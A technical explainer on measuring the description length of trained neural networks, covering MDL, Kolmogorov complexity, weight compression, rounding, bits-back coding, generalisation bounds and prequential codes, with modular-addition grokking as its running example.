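# Measuring the description length of a neural network: weight coding, prequential codes and the local learning coefficient

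## What is the description length of a trained network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. The description length of a trained network is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit it to a receiver, using a code they agreed on beforehand. In the 1960s, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed a theory of information based on the length of computer programs, and from 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned it into a practical method of statistical inference. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* traces this history. Hinton and van Camp applied the method to the weights of neural networks in 1993.

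A network with far more weights than training examples has room to store every example, yet such networks often generalise, answering correctly on examples they never saw. Perhaps the trained network computes something simple despite its size. People want to measure its description length because knowing how much information it contains would help settle this question.

Researchers now propose several ways to measure a trained network's description length. One can compress the file of weights, with or without rounding the weights first. One can also add up the network's loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) over the course of training, or estimate how much room there is around the trained weights in which the loss stays low. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that researchers compress different things, which leaves it unclear whether the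 various notions describe one property or several that share a name. With any of these methods, a low value might mean that the network computes something simple, or only that the weights, the training run or the architecture happened to suit the measure.

### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns each possible message a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. If the sender transmits several messages in a row, the receiver has to know where each codeword ends. Codes usually ensure this by requiring that no codeword begins with another. For three messages, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 meet this requirement, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0.

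A prefix-free code can have only a few short codewords, because each one rules out every other string that begins with it. Using 0 as a codeword, for example, uses up half of all strings. In general, a codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of them. These fractions cannot add up to more than one, so the codeword lengths L(x) must satisfy Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, which is called the Kraft inequality.

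Probabilities obey the same constraint, so codes and probability distributions can be converted into each other. Any code gives a distribution P(x) = 2^(−L(x)), whose total may be less than one. Any distribution P gives a code in which x has length −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole bit. An event of probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an event of probability 1/1024 takes ten. Apart from the rounding, no other code has a shorter average length if the messages come from P.

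A network that outputs probabilities therefore defines a code. A classifier's usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Apart from a constant factor (software mostly uses natural logarithms), this is the number of bits a sender would need to convey the correct answer to someone who has the same network and input.

The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because, as Grünwald notes, one can always design a code afterwards that gives the observed sequence the codeword 1. A code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits, since there are too few short codewords for the rest. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million, so substantial compression is good evidence of structure.

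### Two-part codes and the minimum description length principle

A sender can transmit data D by first describing a hypothesis H about the data and then describing the data using H. This two-part code has length L(H) + L(D|H). Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the sender chooses the hypothesis that minimizes this sum.

A straight line through points scattered around a curve takes few bits to describe, but it leaves large deviations that also have to be encoded. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no deviations, but its coefficients take as many bits as the points did. The shortest total description lies somewhere between. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that memorises its data in a lookup table. The data then need no further bits, but the model is exactly as long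 as the description it saves, so the total is no shorter. Grünwald also warns against the common misreading of MDL as a belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He defends it as a strategy for drawing conclusions from limited data, which can be sensible even when the source of the data is very complicated.

The second part of the code, L(D|H), is just −log₂ P(D|H). The first part is harder to define, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, and the principle so far doesn't determine which code to use. For a neural network, the sender has to choose a precision for the weights and then a code for the rounded values. By the correspondence above, this amounts to choosing a probability distribution over weights before training. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) partly solves this problem by defining a class of "universal"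 two-part codes, each of which compresses any dataset at least as well as any other two-part code, up to an additive constant that does not depend on the data. The constant does depend on the codes, and for a small dataset it may be larger than the rest of the code length.

In Rissanen's later work, the sender uses a single code built from the whole family of hypotheses, instead of describing one hypothesis separately. The encoded data is almost as short as it would be under the hypothesis that, in hindsight, compresses it best. The code of this kind most used with neural networks is the prequential code, in which the sender encodes each data item with a model trained on all the earlier items.

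### Kolmogorov complexity

The most flexible code is a general-purpose programming language. A description of an object is then any program that prints the object and halts, and the object's Kolmogorov complexity K is the length of the shortest such program. A string of N ones has a complexity of about log N, since the program only has to specify N. A typical string of N coin tosses has a complexity of about N, because the shortest program contains little more than the string itself. The first N digits of π look as irregular as coin tosses but have a complexity of about log N, because a short program can compute them. A function is algorithmically simple if a short program computes it, and K is the natural standard for this simplicity because it takes into account any regularity that a program can exploit.

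The value depends on the language, but the shortest programs for an object in two languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. This constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can dominate the result for small ones, since an interpreter may take many thousands of bytes. Grünwald concedes that this invariance theorem "does not say much" for small samples.

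A worse difficulty is that no program computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also state a related theorem of Chaitin's: for any formal system there is a constant such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above it, even though nearly all strings do. They add that on typical machines the constant is often no more than a few thousand.

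We can only bound K from above. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original file, so their joint length is at least K. This holds for any lossless compressor (a codec), including general-purpose ones such as gzip and bzip2. A short code proves that a short description exists, but when the code is long, nobody can rule out a much shorter description for an object the size of a network.

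### A worked case: addition modulo 113

A task is a useful test when we already know how simple its solution is. Addition modulo 113 is a popular choice. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the task is to return the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to write down.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on this task. It had a width of 128, four attention heads and a feed-forward block with 512 hidden units. Those sizes imply 131,072 weights in the feed-forward matrices, 65,536 in the attention heads and about 29,000 in the matrices that read the input and write the output. A few small vectors bring the total to about 227,000.

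| Description | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A program, such as `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113` in Python | 20 bytes |
| The answers to the 30% of questions used for training | 3.3 kB |
| The answers to all 12,769 questions | 10.9 kB |
| The transformer's weights as 32-bit numbers | 0.9 MB |

The weight file is more than 80 times as long as the table of answers and some 45,000 times as long as the program, so a two-part code that starts with this file is far longer than a code that uses no model. Nanda and colleagues report a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for their network, and at that rate the second part would need less than a hundredth of a bit for all 12,769 answers. The total length therefore depends almost entirely on how the sender describes the model.

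The difference has practical consequences, because description lengths enter into guarantees about generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound of this form, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and any upper bound on the trained model's complexity K can replace K. With the table's 3,831 training examples and δ = 0.05, a 20-byte description limits the gap between training and test error to about 0.15. The full answer table gives a limit of 3.4, and the raw weight file gives a limit of about 31. Both limits are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

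The same task is the standard setting for grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the questions for 40,000 passes. It soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the rest, as expected if it had memorised its examples. Accuracy on the unseen questions climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. This happened consistently when training included weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and did not happen without such regularisation.

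Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network's internals and found that it turns a and b into sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these by trigonometric identities into sines and cosines of a + b, and gives each candidate answer c a score that peaks when c is the correct remainder. This mechanism developed gradually before accuracy jumped, and the jump came while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. For part of training, the weights therefore held both a rule and part of a table of memorised answers, and a measure of their information content has to account for both.

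### Weights, function and training run

"The description length of the network" can refer to at least three different objects.

Read most literally, the description length of a trained network is the length of a code for its weight vector. Such a code has to specify 227,000 particular numbers, and much of their content is left over from the random starting values and the randomness of training. DeMoss and colleagues found that this noise dominates the size of a compressed weight file. They therefore let the loss rise by a small amount, the loss tolerance ε, and look for the most compressible weights within that limit. Even so, the length of a code for the parameters tends to grow with their number. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with billions of parameters trained on only a few data points. The random seed and those few points must give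 a short description of the model, but its parameters look neither sparse nor regular and can be rounded only so coarsely. The local learning coefficient also concerns the weights, although it is not itself a code length. It is the exponent at which the volume of low-loss weights around the trained ones shrinks as the tolerated excess loss goes to zero.

The function is what the network does with its inputs, whatever weights it uses to do so. Many weight vectors give the same function. If one reorders the 512 hidden units of the transformer and rearranges the connecting weights to match, every output stays as it was. There are 512! such orders, so a code that conveys the stored order can spend log₂ 512! ≈ 3,900 bits on it, about 24 times the length of the whole Python program, for information that affects no answer. Algorithmic simplicity is a property of the function. It is also indifferent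 to the method by which the network arrives at its answers: the trigonometric detour and the one-line program have the same table of answers, and the shortest program for that table is the same in both cases. (A network's full output is a set of probabilities, and two networks can agree on every answer while they differ in these. One has to say which of the two counts as the function.)

A receiver with the same architecture, starting weights, optimiser and inputs needs only the training labels to repeat the training run and get identical weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used a prequential code in this way to transmit the labels and model together without sending any weights. In the modular task, the uncompressed labels take 3.3 kB, while the weights take 0.9 MB. Such a code measures a different quantity, which *Excess Description Length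 of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) defines a "simple" model as one that a learner acquires from few examples. Qiu and colleagues object that the prequential code length grows with the dataset even when the network has stopped learning from it. Their requential code transmits synthetic data for training a student network, using a number of bits close to the student's divergence from its teacher.

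All these lengths depend on what the receiver already has. For the prequential code, Yang and colleagues list this as the architecture, the initialisation, the optimiser with its settings and the unlabelled inputs. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that the prequential length bounds the complexity of the data only after adding the length of the learning algorithm. This extra length does not affect comparisons between datasets under the same learner, but it matters a good deal when comparing learners, because a learner designed with the task in mind may already contain most of the information needed to solve it.

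In the modular task, a receiver with the right software does not need the labels either, because they follow a rule. A script of perhaps a few kilobytes could generate the table, pick the training questions with a stated seed, train the network and print its weights exactly, assuming that the arithmetic is reproducible to the last bit. The same script could print the weights of the network that has only memorised if it stopped training earlier, so the two descriptions differ only in the step at which to stop. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weight vector is therefore small both before and after grokking, and can hardly be what separates the two networks. DeMoss and colleagues expect a network that memorises random labels to have high complexity, which is right if the labels really are random, but the labels in this task follow a rule.

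By contrast, a 20-byte program can reproduce the network's whole function after grokking. Before grokking, the network's wrong answers on unseen questions follow no evident rule, so the obvious ways to describe the function are the training script or a table that takes kilobytes.

Finzi and colleagues raise the same difficulty with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by the classical definitions the large trained network contains almost no information. They consider this clearly wrong, so they count only descriptions that a receiver with limited computing time can use. A practical compressor such as gzip implicitly imposes such a limit, because it does not retrain networks. Its output may therefore distinguish cases that the exact Kolmogorov complexity of the weights would not, but the distinction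 depends on the compressor and needs checking.

### Four tests for a measure

These distinctions suggest four questions to put to any proposed measure.

1. What does it provably bound? A compressed weight file with its decompressor bounds the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights from above. If nobody can reconstruct the object from the bits counted, the number bounds nothing until someone supplies a separate proof.

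2. Does it ignore function-preserving changes, those that leave every output of the network the same? If reordering the hidden units changes the value, the measure describes at least in part how the function is stored.

3. What does it take as given? In the extreme case the receiver already holds the trained network, and one bit is enough to point to it. Two values are comparable only if they assume the same shared knowledge, and this includes the architecture and the learning algorithm.

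4. Does it rank known cases correctly? In the modular task, a network that has learned the rule should come out below one that has memorised its examples, and a network trained on random answers should not come out below either. Success on a single grokking run is weak evidence, however. Weight decay both brings about the generalisation and shrinks the weights, so a measure that responded only to the size of the weights could pass as well.

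## What does the size of a compressed weight file measure?

The simplest way to estimate a trained network's description length is to compress its weight file and measure the compressed size. If the compressor is lossless, this size plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity. Whether the size also reflects anything the network has learned depends on how computers store weights.

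### Exponents and mantissas

Most weight files hold floating-point numbers, which are a base-2 version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that gives the power of two, and a mantissa that gives the digits after the leading 1:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The 32-bit format FP32 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. Most recent language models use the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps the sign and exponent but shortens the mantissa to 7 bits. The weight 0.02, for example, equals 1.28 × 2^(−6). BF16 stores its exponent as 121 and its mantissa as 36/128, which gives 0.02002.

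The exponent has 256 possible values and covers magnitudes from about 10^(−38) to 10^38, but trained networks use few of these values. Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *ZipNN*, found only around 40 in the language models they examined, and the 12 most common accounted for almost 99.9% of the weights. The exponent changes by one only when a weight doubles or halves, so weights of broadly similar size share a handful of exponents.

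One can work this out for weights that are pure noise. If the weights follow a Gaussian bell curve whose standard deviation is a power of two, the exponents have these frequencies:

| Magnitude, in standard deviations | Share of weights | Ideal codeword, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 1.9 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 30.0% | 1.7 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 18.6% | 2.4 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 9.8% | 3.4 |
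| below 1/8 (many exponents) | 9.9% | 4.3 or more |

The average codeword length, weighted by these shares, is the entropy of the exponent. No code that treats the exponents as independent draws has a shorter average. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate this entropy as 2.545 bits for a standard Gaussian, out of the 8 bits the format allots. The sign and mantissa offer almost no savings, since their combined entropy is 7.92 bits out of 8. Both signs are equally likely, and the bell curve is nearly flat between one power of two and the next, so all mantissas are about equally common. Gaussian noise in BF16 therefore compresses to about 10.46 bits per weight, or 65% of its original size.

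Trained networks come out almost the same. Zhu and colleagues measured exponent entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits in the largest groups of weights of Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and *ZipServ* (2026) gives 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. If we take 2.6 bits as typical, we can predict the compressed size of a BF16 model by hand:

(1 + 7 + 2.6) / 16 ≈ 66%

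For FP32 the same calculation gives (1 + 23 + 2.6) / 32 ≈ 83%. Hershcovitch and colleagues measured 66.3% for Mistral and 66.4% for Llama 3.1, both in BF16, and 83.0% for the language model BERT and 83.3% for the speech model wav2vec, both in FP32. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compressed 15 language models with 7 to 405 billion weights to between 68% and 72% of their original size. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to vision, speech and image-generation models, whose exponents also shrank to roughly a third of their original size. A compressor finds about as much redundancy in each of these networks as it would in random numbers, even though the networks do very different things.

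Hershcovitch and colleagues also shuffled a model's weights at random, which destroys the function it computes, and then compressed the exponents with zstd. The compression ratio changed by at most 0.05%. The saving depends only on how often each exponent occurs, which shuffling doesn't change.

Some files compress much further. The language model T5 shrank to 33.7% of its size, but its file stores BF16 weights in 32 bits each, and the last 16 bits are always zero. After compression, T5 takes 10.8 bits per weight and Mistral takes 10.6, so T5's smaller percentage does not mean that it is twice as simple.

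The size of a compressed weight file depends more on the compressor than on the network. On the same Llama 3.1 weights, the codec LZ4 saved nothing, because it works by replacing repeated sequences of bytes, which weight files hardly contain. The codec zstd reduced the file to 77.7% of its original size, and Hershcovitch and colleagues' own program, which separates the exponents from the other bits before coding them, reduced it to 66.4%.

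Training does affect the exponents somewhat. Bravo and colleagues trained four kinds of network from scratch with several optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates) and measured the exponent entropy over the first 1,000 updates. In the transformers and the simplest network, Adam raised it more than the other optimisers, while AdamW and Muon left it fairly stable. They suggest that the optimiser causes the concentration of exponents. The Gaussian calculation shows that the exponents would be concentrated without such a cause, though the optimiser may well explain differences of a few tenths of a bit. Simply shrinking the weights has almost no effect on the entropy. Zhu and colleagues prove that multiplying all weights by a constant mostly shifts the exponents together, and if the constant is a power of two, the entropy doesn't change, apart from rounding at the ends of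 the range.

A lossless code for a network can be much shorter if the receiver already has a related network. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed three versions of the language model RoBERTa that had been further trained on tweets for different purposes. Each version compressed to about 84% of its original size on its own, but the difference between two versions compressed to 56% on average. Because each figure depends on what the receiver already has, neither is the true information content of a RoBERTa model.

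For the modular-addition transformer of the previous section, a lossless code would reduce the 0.9 MB weight file to perhaps 0.75 MB, still about 70 times the size of the complete answer table. The mantissas alone take 0.65 MB. To shrink the file much further, the sender has to drop digits that the network doesn't need.

### Rounding the weights before coding them

A sender who accepts a small rise in loss can use the following procedure:

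1. Choose a step size Δ and round every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ.
2. Run the rounded network and check that its loss has risen by no more than ε. If it has risen further, discard this step size.
3. Count how often each multiple occurs and give the common ones short codewords. This is entropy coding.
4. Add whatever else the receiver needs for decoding, namely the step size and the table of codewords or frequencies (the codebook).
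5. Try other step sizes and keep the shortest message that passed the check.

*Cool-chic 5.0* (2026) uses a similar method. It compresses an image by training a small network to reproduce it and then transmitting the network. The encoder rounds the network with each candidate step size, decodes the image to measure the loss in quality, and keeps the step size with the best trade-off between quality and file size.

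If the codec treats the N rounded weights as independent draws, the length of the message is

L ≈ N × H + C, with H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of weights that round to the i-th multiple, and C is the length of the codebook. Suppose the 227,000 weights of the modular-addition transformer followed a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The lengths would then be:

| Step size Δ | Entropy per weight | Total length |
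|---|---|---|
| σ/4 | 4.05 bits | 115 kB |
| σ/2 | 3.06 bits | 87 kB |
| σ | 2.10 bits | 60 kB |
| 2σ | 1.24 bits | 35 kB |

At Δ = σ nearly all weights round to one of nine values, so the codebook takes a few dozen bytes and we can ignore it. But codebooks can make up most of the file if the sender uses many of them. A separate codebook of sixteen 32-bit values for every 128 weights would add 4 bits per weight, which is more than the coded weights take up in most rows of the table.

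Doubling the step saves about one bit per weight. *LazyWeights* (Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali, 2026) expresses this as H ≈ h(w) − log₂ Δ, where h(w) depends only on the distribution of the unrounded weights. The approximation holds for fine steps, but coarse steps save less than it gives. By this formula, making the steps 1.25 times as wide should save 0.32 bits per weight, but Sanyal and colleagues saved only about 0.2 on the language model Phi-3-mini, whose weights they had already reduced to 4 bits.

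Even the coarsest step in the table gives a message three times as long as the 10.9 kB answer table. To match the answer table, the code would have to average 0.38 bits per weight. *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding* (Conzelmann and Bamler, 2025) explains that an arithmetic coder can use a fraction of a bit per weight because it packs many weights into one string. But an average as low as 0.38 bits requires most weights to have the same value, which in practice is zero.

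Pruning shrinks the file by setting unimportant weights to zero. The sender then has to send the positions and values of the remaining weights. If 10% remain and each value takes 3 bits, the positions take 0.47 bits per original weight and the values 0.30, for a total of 22 kB. If only 2% remain, the total falls to 5.7 kB. The formula needs no special treatment for pruning, because zero is just a very common symbol. Conzelmann and Bamler therefore treat pruning as a limiting case of entropy-coded rounding.

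Low-rank factoring exploits regularities across a whole matrix. It replaces an m × n matrix with the product of an m × r and an r × n matrix, so the sender transmits r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, although the factors may need finer quantization steps than the original matrix did. For example, the modular-addition transformer represents its inputs by a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies. If its 113 × 128 input matrix held nothing else, the matrix would have rank 10 at most, and 2,410 numbers would describe its 14,464 entries. An entropy coder that treats the entries as independent could not exploit this structure.

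*Deep Compression* (2015) is the classic example of combining these steps. It pruned image classifiers, made groups of the remaining weights share a value, retrained the shared values and applied a Huffman code, a standard kind of entropy code. This reduced the classifier AlexNet from 240 MB to 6.9 MB, or about 0.9 bits per original weight, with no loss of accuracy.

Newer methods mostly improve the rounding. The nearest multiple is often not the best choice, because a slightly less accurate value may have a much shorter codeword, and later weights can compensate for the error in earlier ones. Conzelmann and Bamler minimise the error in each layer's output plus λ times the code length, where λ sets the trade-off between the two. They report files 20 to 40% smaller than those of NNCodec, an established program for compressing networks, at the same performance. Any rounded code therefore gives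 only an upper bound on the network's description length, and a few years of engineering can lower that bound by a third without us learning anything new about the network.

### Why a weight that tolerates noise needs fewer bits

The procedure above gives all weights in a network, or at least in a layer, the same precision, although the loss may depend heavily on one weight and hardly at all on another. Hinton and van Camp's 1993 scheme sets the precision of each weight separately. Training gives each weight a bell curve Q, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single value. It minimises the average loss for weights drawn from these curves plus the code length of the weights, which is shorter when the curves are wide. A weight's curve can therefore become wide only if noise in that weight barely raises the loss.

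The sender and receiver have agreed in advance on another bell curve P, the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. To transmit a weight, the sender draws a value from Q and encodes it under P. This looks expensive, since a value with many digits needs a long codeword. The "bits-back" argument is that the receiver gets most of these bits back:

1. The sender takes a random-looking string that the receiver wants anyway, such as another compressed file, and uses some of its bits to pick the value w from Q. This consumes −log₂ Q(w) bits of the string, plus a term for the number of digits.
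2. The sender transmits w using the code for P. This costs −log₂ P(w) bits, plus the same term for the digits. The sender then transmits the training labels, encoded with the help of the weights.
3. The receiver, who already has the inputs, decodes the weights and labels. The receiver can now repeat the training and obtain Q.
4. From Q and w, the receiver works out which bits the sender used to pick w, and so has part of the other file without further transmission.

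The net cost is log₂(Q(w)/P(w)), because the term for the digits cancels. Its average over Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two bell curves it comes to

log₂(s/σ) + ((σ² + μ²)/s² − 1) / (2 ln 2) bits

For a prior with s = 1, a weight with mean 0.5 takes 6.1 bits to encode if it tolerates noise of only σ = 0.01, 2.8 bits at σ = 0.1, and 0.6 bits at σ = 0.5. A weight whose distribution matches the prior takes no bits, because the receiver could have drawn it without any message. When σ is small, halving the tolerated noise adds about one bit, just as halving the step size does when we round.

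The complete code length is the sum of these costs and the average number of bits for the labels. It is an upper bound on the length of the code one gets by averaging the predictions of all weight vectors under the prior. It does not bound the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular weight vector, since the sender never has to choose one carefully. The bound may be loose in practice because Hinton and van Camp's curves are independent, so they can't represent two weights that may each vary widely provided they vary together. Blier and Ollivier found that, on the same networks, such variational codes were much longer than prequential codes, which the next section covers.

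### What a short code guarantees about generalisation

The bound on test error quoted in the first section includes a description length. The bound follows from the Kraft inequality in a few lines, and the derivation shows what we can and cannot prove with compressed files.

Take a network fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its error on n independent training examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). A trained network was not fixed beforehand, so we need a guarantee that covers every network the training might have produced. Suppose we accept a total probability of failure δ. We allow each network h a share δ × 2^(−L(h)) of it, where L(h) is its length under a prefix-free code. By the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the share and solving for t gives, with probability at least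 1 − δ and for all networks at once,

test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The right-hand side exceeds 1, which makes the bound uninformative, once L is more than about 2.9 bits per training example. The modular-addition task has 3,831 training examples, so the whole network would have to fit into about 1.4 kB, or 0.05 bits per weight, for the bound to be informative. The compressed AlexNet is also far too large. Its 6.9 MB amount to about 43 bits for each of the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images, which gives a bound of 3.9 on the gap between training and test error.

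Ordinary training followed by good compression thus rarely gives a useful bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained one in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) by changing the training. They start from random weights w₀ and allow only weights of the form w = w₀ + Aθ, where A is a random matrix. The receiver can generate both A and w₀ from a short seed. Training adjusts only θ, which may have a few thousand entries even if w has millions. They then round the entries of θ to a small set of values, which they also train, and compress the result with an arithmetic coder. If θ has 1,000 entries at 2 bits each and there are 50,000 training examples, the gap is at most 0.12. In later work on language models, Lotfi and colleagues combined the random subspace with low-rank factoring.

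Their bounds belong to the PAC-Bayes family, in which the divergence between Q and P replaces L ln 2. Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code therefore also gives a bound, in this case on the average error of networks drawn from Q.

All these guarantees apply only to the compressed network. If rounding has changed the weights, the bound uses the rounded network's training error and limits that network's error on new examples from the same source as the training data. It doesn't cover the unrounded network, let alone one trained in the usual way without the random subspace. Lotfi and colleagues show that some networks fit the data well and have short descriptions. This makes it plausible that ordinary networks generalise for a similar reason, but doesn't prove it.

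A long code doesn't prove that a network needs a long description, because a shorter code may exist. A short code limits the gap between training and test error, but both errors can still be high, as with a network that gives the same answer to every question. The bound doesn't depend on why the code is short, so the designer can assign short descriptions to whichever networks they like, as long as they choose the code before seeing the data.

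### Does a small file mean a simple network?

If we round and code two networks and one file is smaller, the difference might come from ε. DeMoss and colleagues found that their estimate of a network's complexity falls as they allow more distortion, though its rise and fall over a training run kept the same shape. For two different networks, changing ε can even change which one has the shorter code. Suppose network A has 10,000 weights that need 8 bits each, and network B has 30,000 weights that need 2.1 bits each. B has the shorter code, at 63,000 bits against 80,000. Near a minimum the loss typically grows with the square of the rounding error, so cutting ε by a factor of 16 means dividing the step size by four. This adds about 2 bits per weight, which makes A's code shorter, at 100,000 bits against 123,000. Neither value of ε is the correct one. How fast the code grows as ε shrinks is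 arguably more informative than its length at any single ε, and the learning coefficient measures something close to this growth rate.

The choice of data for checking the loss also matters. Sanyal and colleagues allow a language model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) to rise by 1% or 3.5% on a standard text collection. A 1% rise is only 0.014 bits per token, but a model that changes this little on average text can change more on other data. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which rounding a small reasoning model to 8 bits lowered its average score on mathematics, science and programming problems from 48.8% to 44.3%. A code length at a given ε therefore describes a network that behaves like the original on the data used for the check, but perhaps not on other data.

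The method of choosing step sizes also affects the file size. Conzelmann and Bamler divide the range up to a layer's largest weight into equal steps. If one outlier is ten times larger than any other weight and the number of steps stays the same, every step becomes ten times wider, and the entropy of the other weights falls by up to 3.3 bits each. If the result then fails the check against ε, the sender has to use more steps. The popular program llama.cpp instead fits separate steps to small blocks of weights. Sanyal and colleagues point out that this spreads the rounded values evenly over the available range, so entropy coding saves little. That probably explains why Hershcovitch and colleagues could not compress some files in llama.cpp's format at all, while files from two other rounding methods shrank to between 85% and 91% of their original size. The best scheme also varies between networks.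 At a 3.5% tolerance, Sanyal and colleagues got the smallest file for Mistral-7B by sharing one step across 256 weights and widening it by half. For Phi-3-mini at 1%, they kept separate steps and widened them by a quarter.

Regularisation can make a network more compressible. *Float8@2bits* (2026) adjusts the weights before coding to reduce the sum of their absolute values, and reports that this reliably lowers the entropy. DeMoss and colleagues add a penalty during training to make networks compress well. This is legitimate if the aim is a short code or a generalisation bound. But if only one of two networks was trained with the penalty, comparing their file sizes mainly shows that the penalty worked. Weight decay is a milder case, and it matters for the measurements, discussed later, that DeMoss and colleagues made on grokking networks with rounding and bzip2.

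Finally, the file size depends on which regularities the codec can exploit. Most of the programs above code each weight independently. Bravo and colleagues looked for relations between neighbouring weights by coding exponents in pairs, and the entropy fell by 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent. Some of that drop would occur with random data too, since they prove that the entropy counted in pairs can never be higher than the entropy counted singly. *EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) rounds weights jointly on an eight-dimensional lattice and uses some coordinates to predict others. None of these methods would detect that a matrix contains sines at five frequencies. They would also use bits to encode the order of the hidden units, which has no effect on the output.

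The file, the decoder and a program that runs the architecture are together enough to compute every output, so their total size is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the rounded network's function. But the smaller of two files need not belong to the simpler function. A network with 10,000 weights, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, takes 1.25 kB, and there is no reason to expect a much shorter program to compute the same function. The modular-addition transformer, rounded at Δ = σ as in the table above, would take 60 kB if it still worked at that precision, yet 20 bytes of Python give the same answers.

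## What does prequential coding measure?

Even after heavy rounding, the weight file of the modular-addition transformer is longer than the table of answers. A prequential code avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits only the training labels, and the receiver uses them to train the same network. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the statistician A. Philip Dawid introduced the approach in 1984.

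### Sending the labels one at a time

The sender and receiver first agree on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser with all its settings, and a seed for anything random in the training. Both have the inputs (images, for example) in the same order, but only the sender has the labels. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the first label with a default prediction, which usually gives every class the same probability.
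2. The receiver decodes the label. Both sides train the network on this one example and get identical weights.
3. The sender encodes the second label using the probabilities that this network gives for the second input. The receiver has the same network and can decode the label.
4. Both sides train on the first two examples, and they continue in this way until the last label.

If p_i stands for the predictions of the network trained on the first i − 1 examples, the total length is

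L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i), summed over i = 1 to n

Each prediction depends only on labels that the receiver already has. Multiplying the predictions therefore gives a single probability distribution over all possible label sequences, so a code of this length exists, to within about one bit for the whole sequence. At the end, the receiver can train on the complete dataset to get the final network without any further message.

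The network predicts each label before training on it, so memorising earlier labels doesn't by itself shorten the code. The total code is short only if the network starts generalising to new examples early in the sequence.

### Training in blocks

Retraining after every label is far too expensive. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. A single pass over each of the 60,000 growing training sets would process 1.8 billion images, or 30,000 times as many as one pass over the full dataset. In practice, researchers divide the data into blocks, train only at the block boundaries, and use each network to encode the whole of the next block. Here is an invented example with 1,600 images in ten classes:

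| Labels encoded | Examples in training | Average bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.7 | 280 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.4 | 320 |

The total is 1,372 bits. Without a model, the labels would take 5,315.

If we plot the loss on the next item against the number of examples seen so far, each row of the table is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is their average loss. The total code length is the area under the resulting staircase. With one label per block, the staircase becomes the curve of next-item loss, and the area under it is the exact prequential code length.

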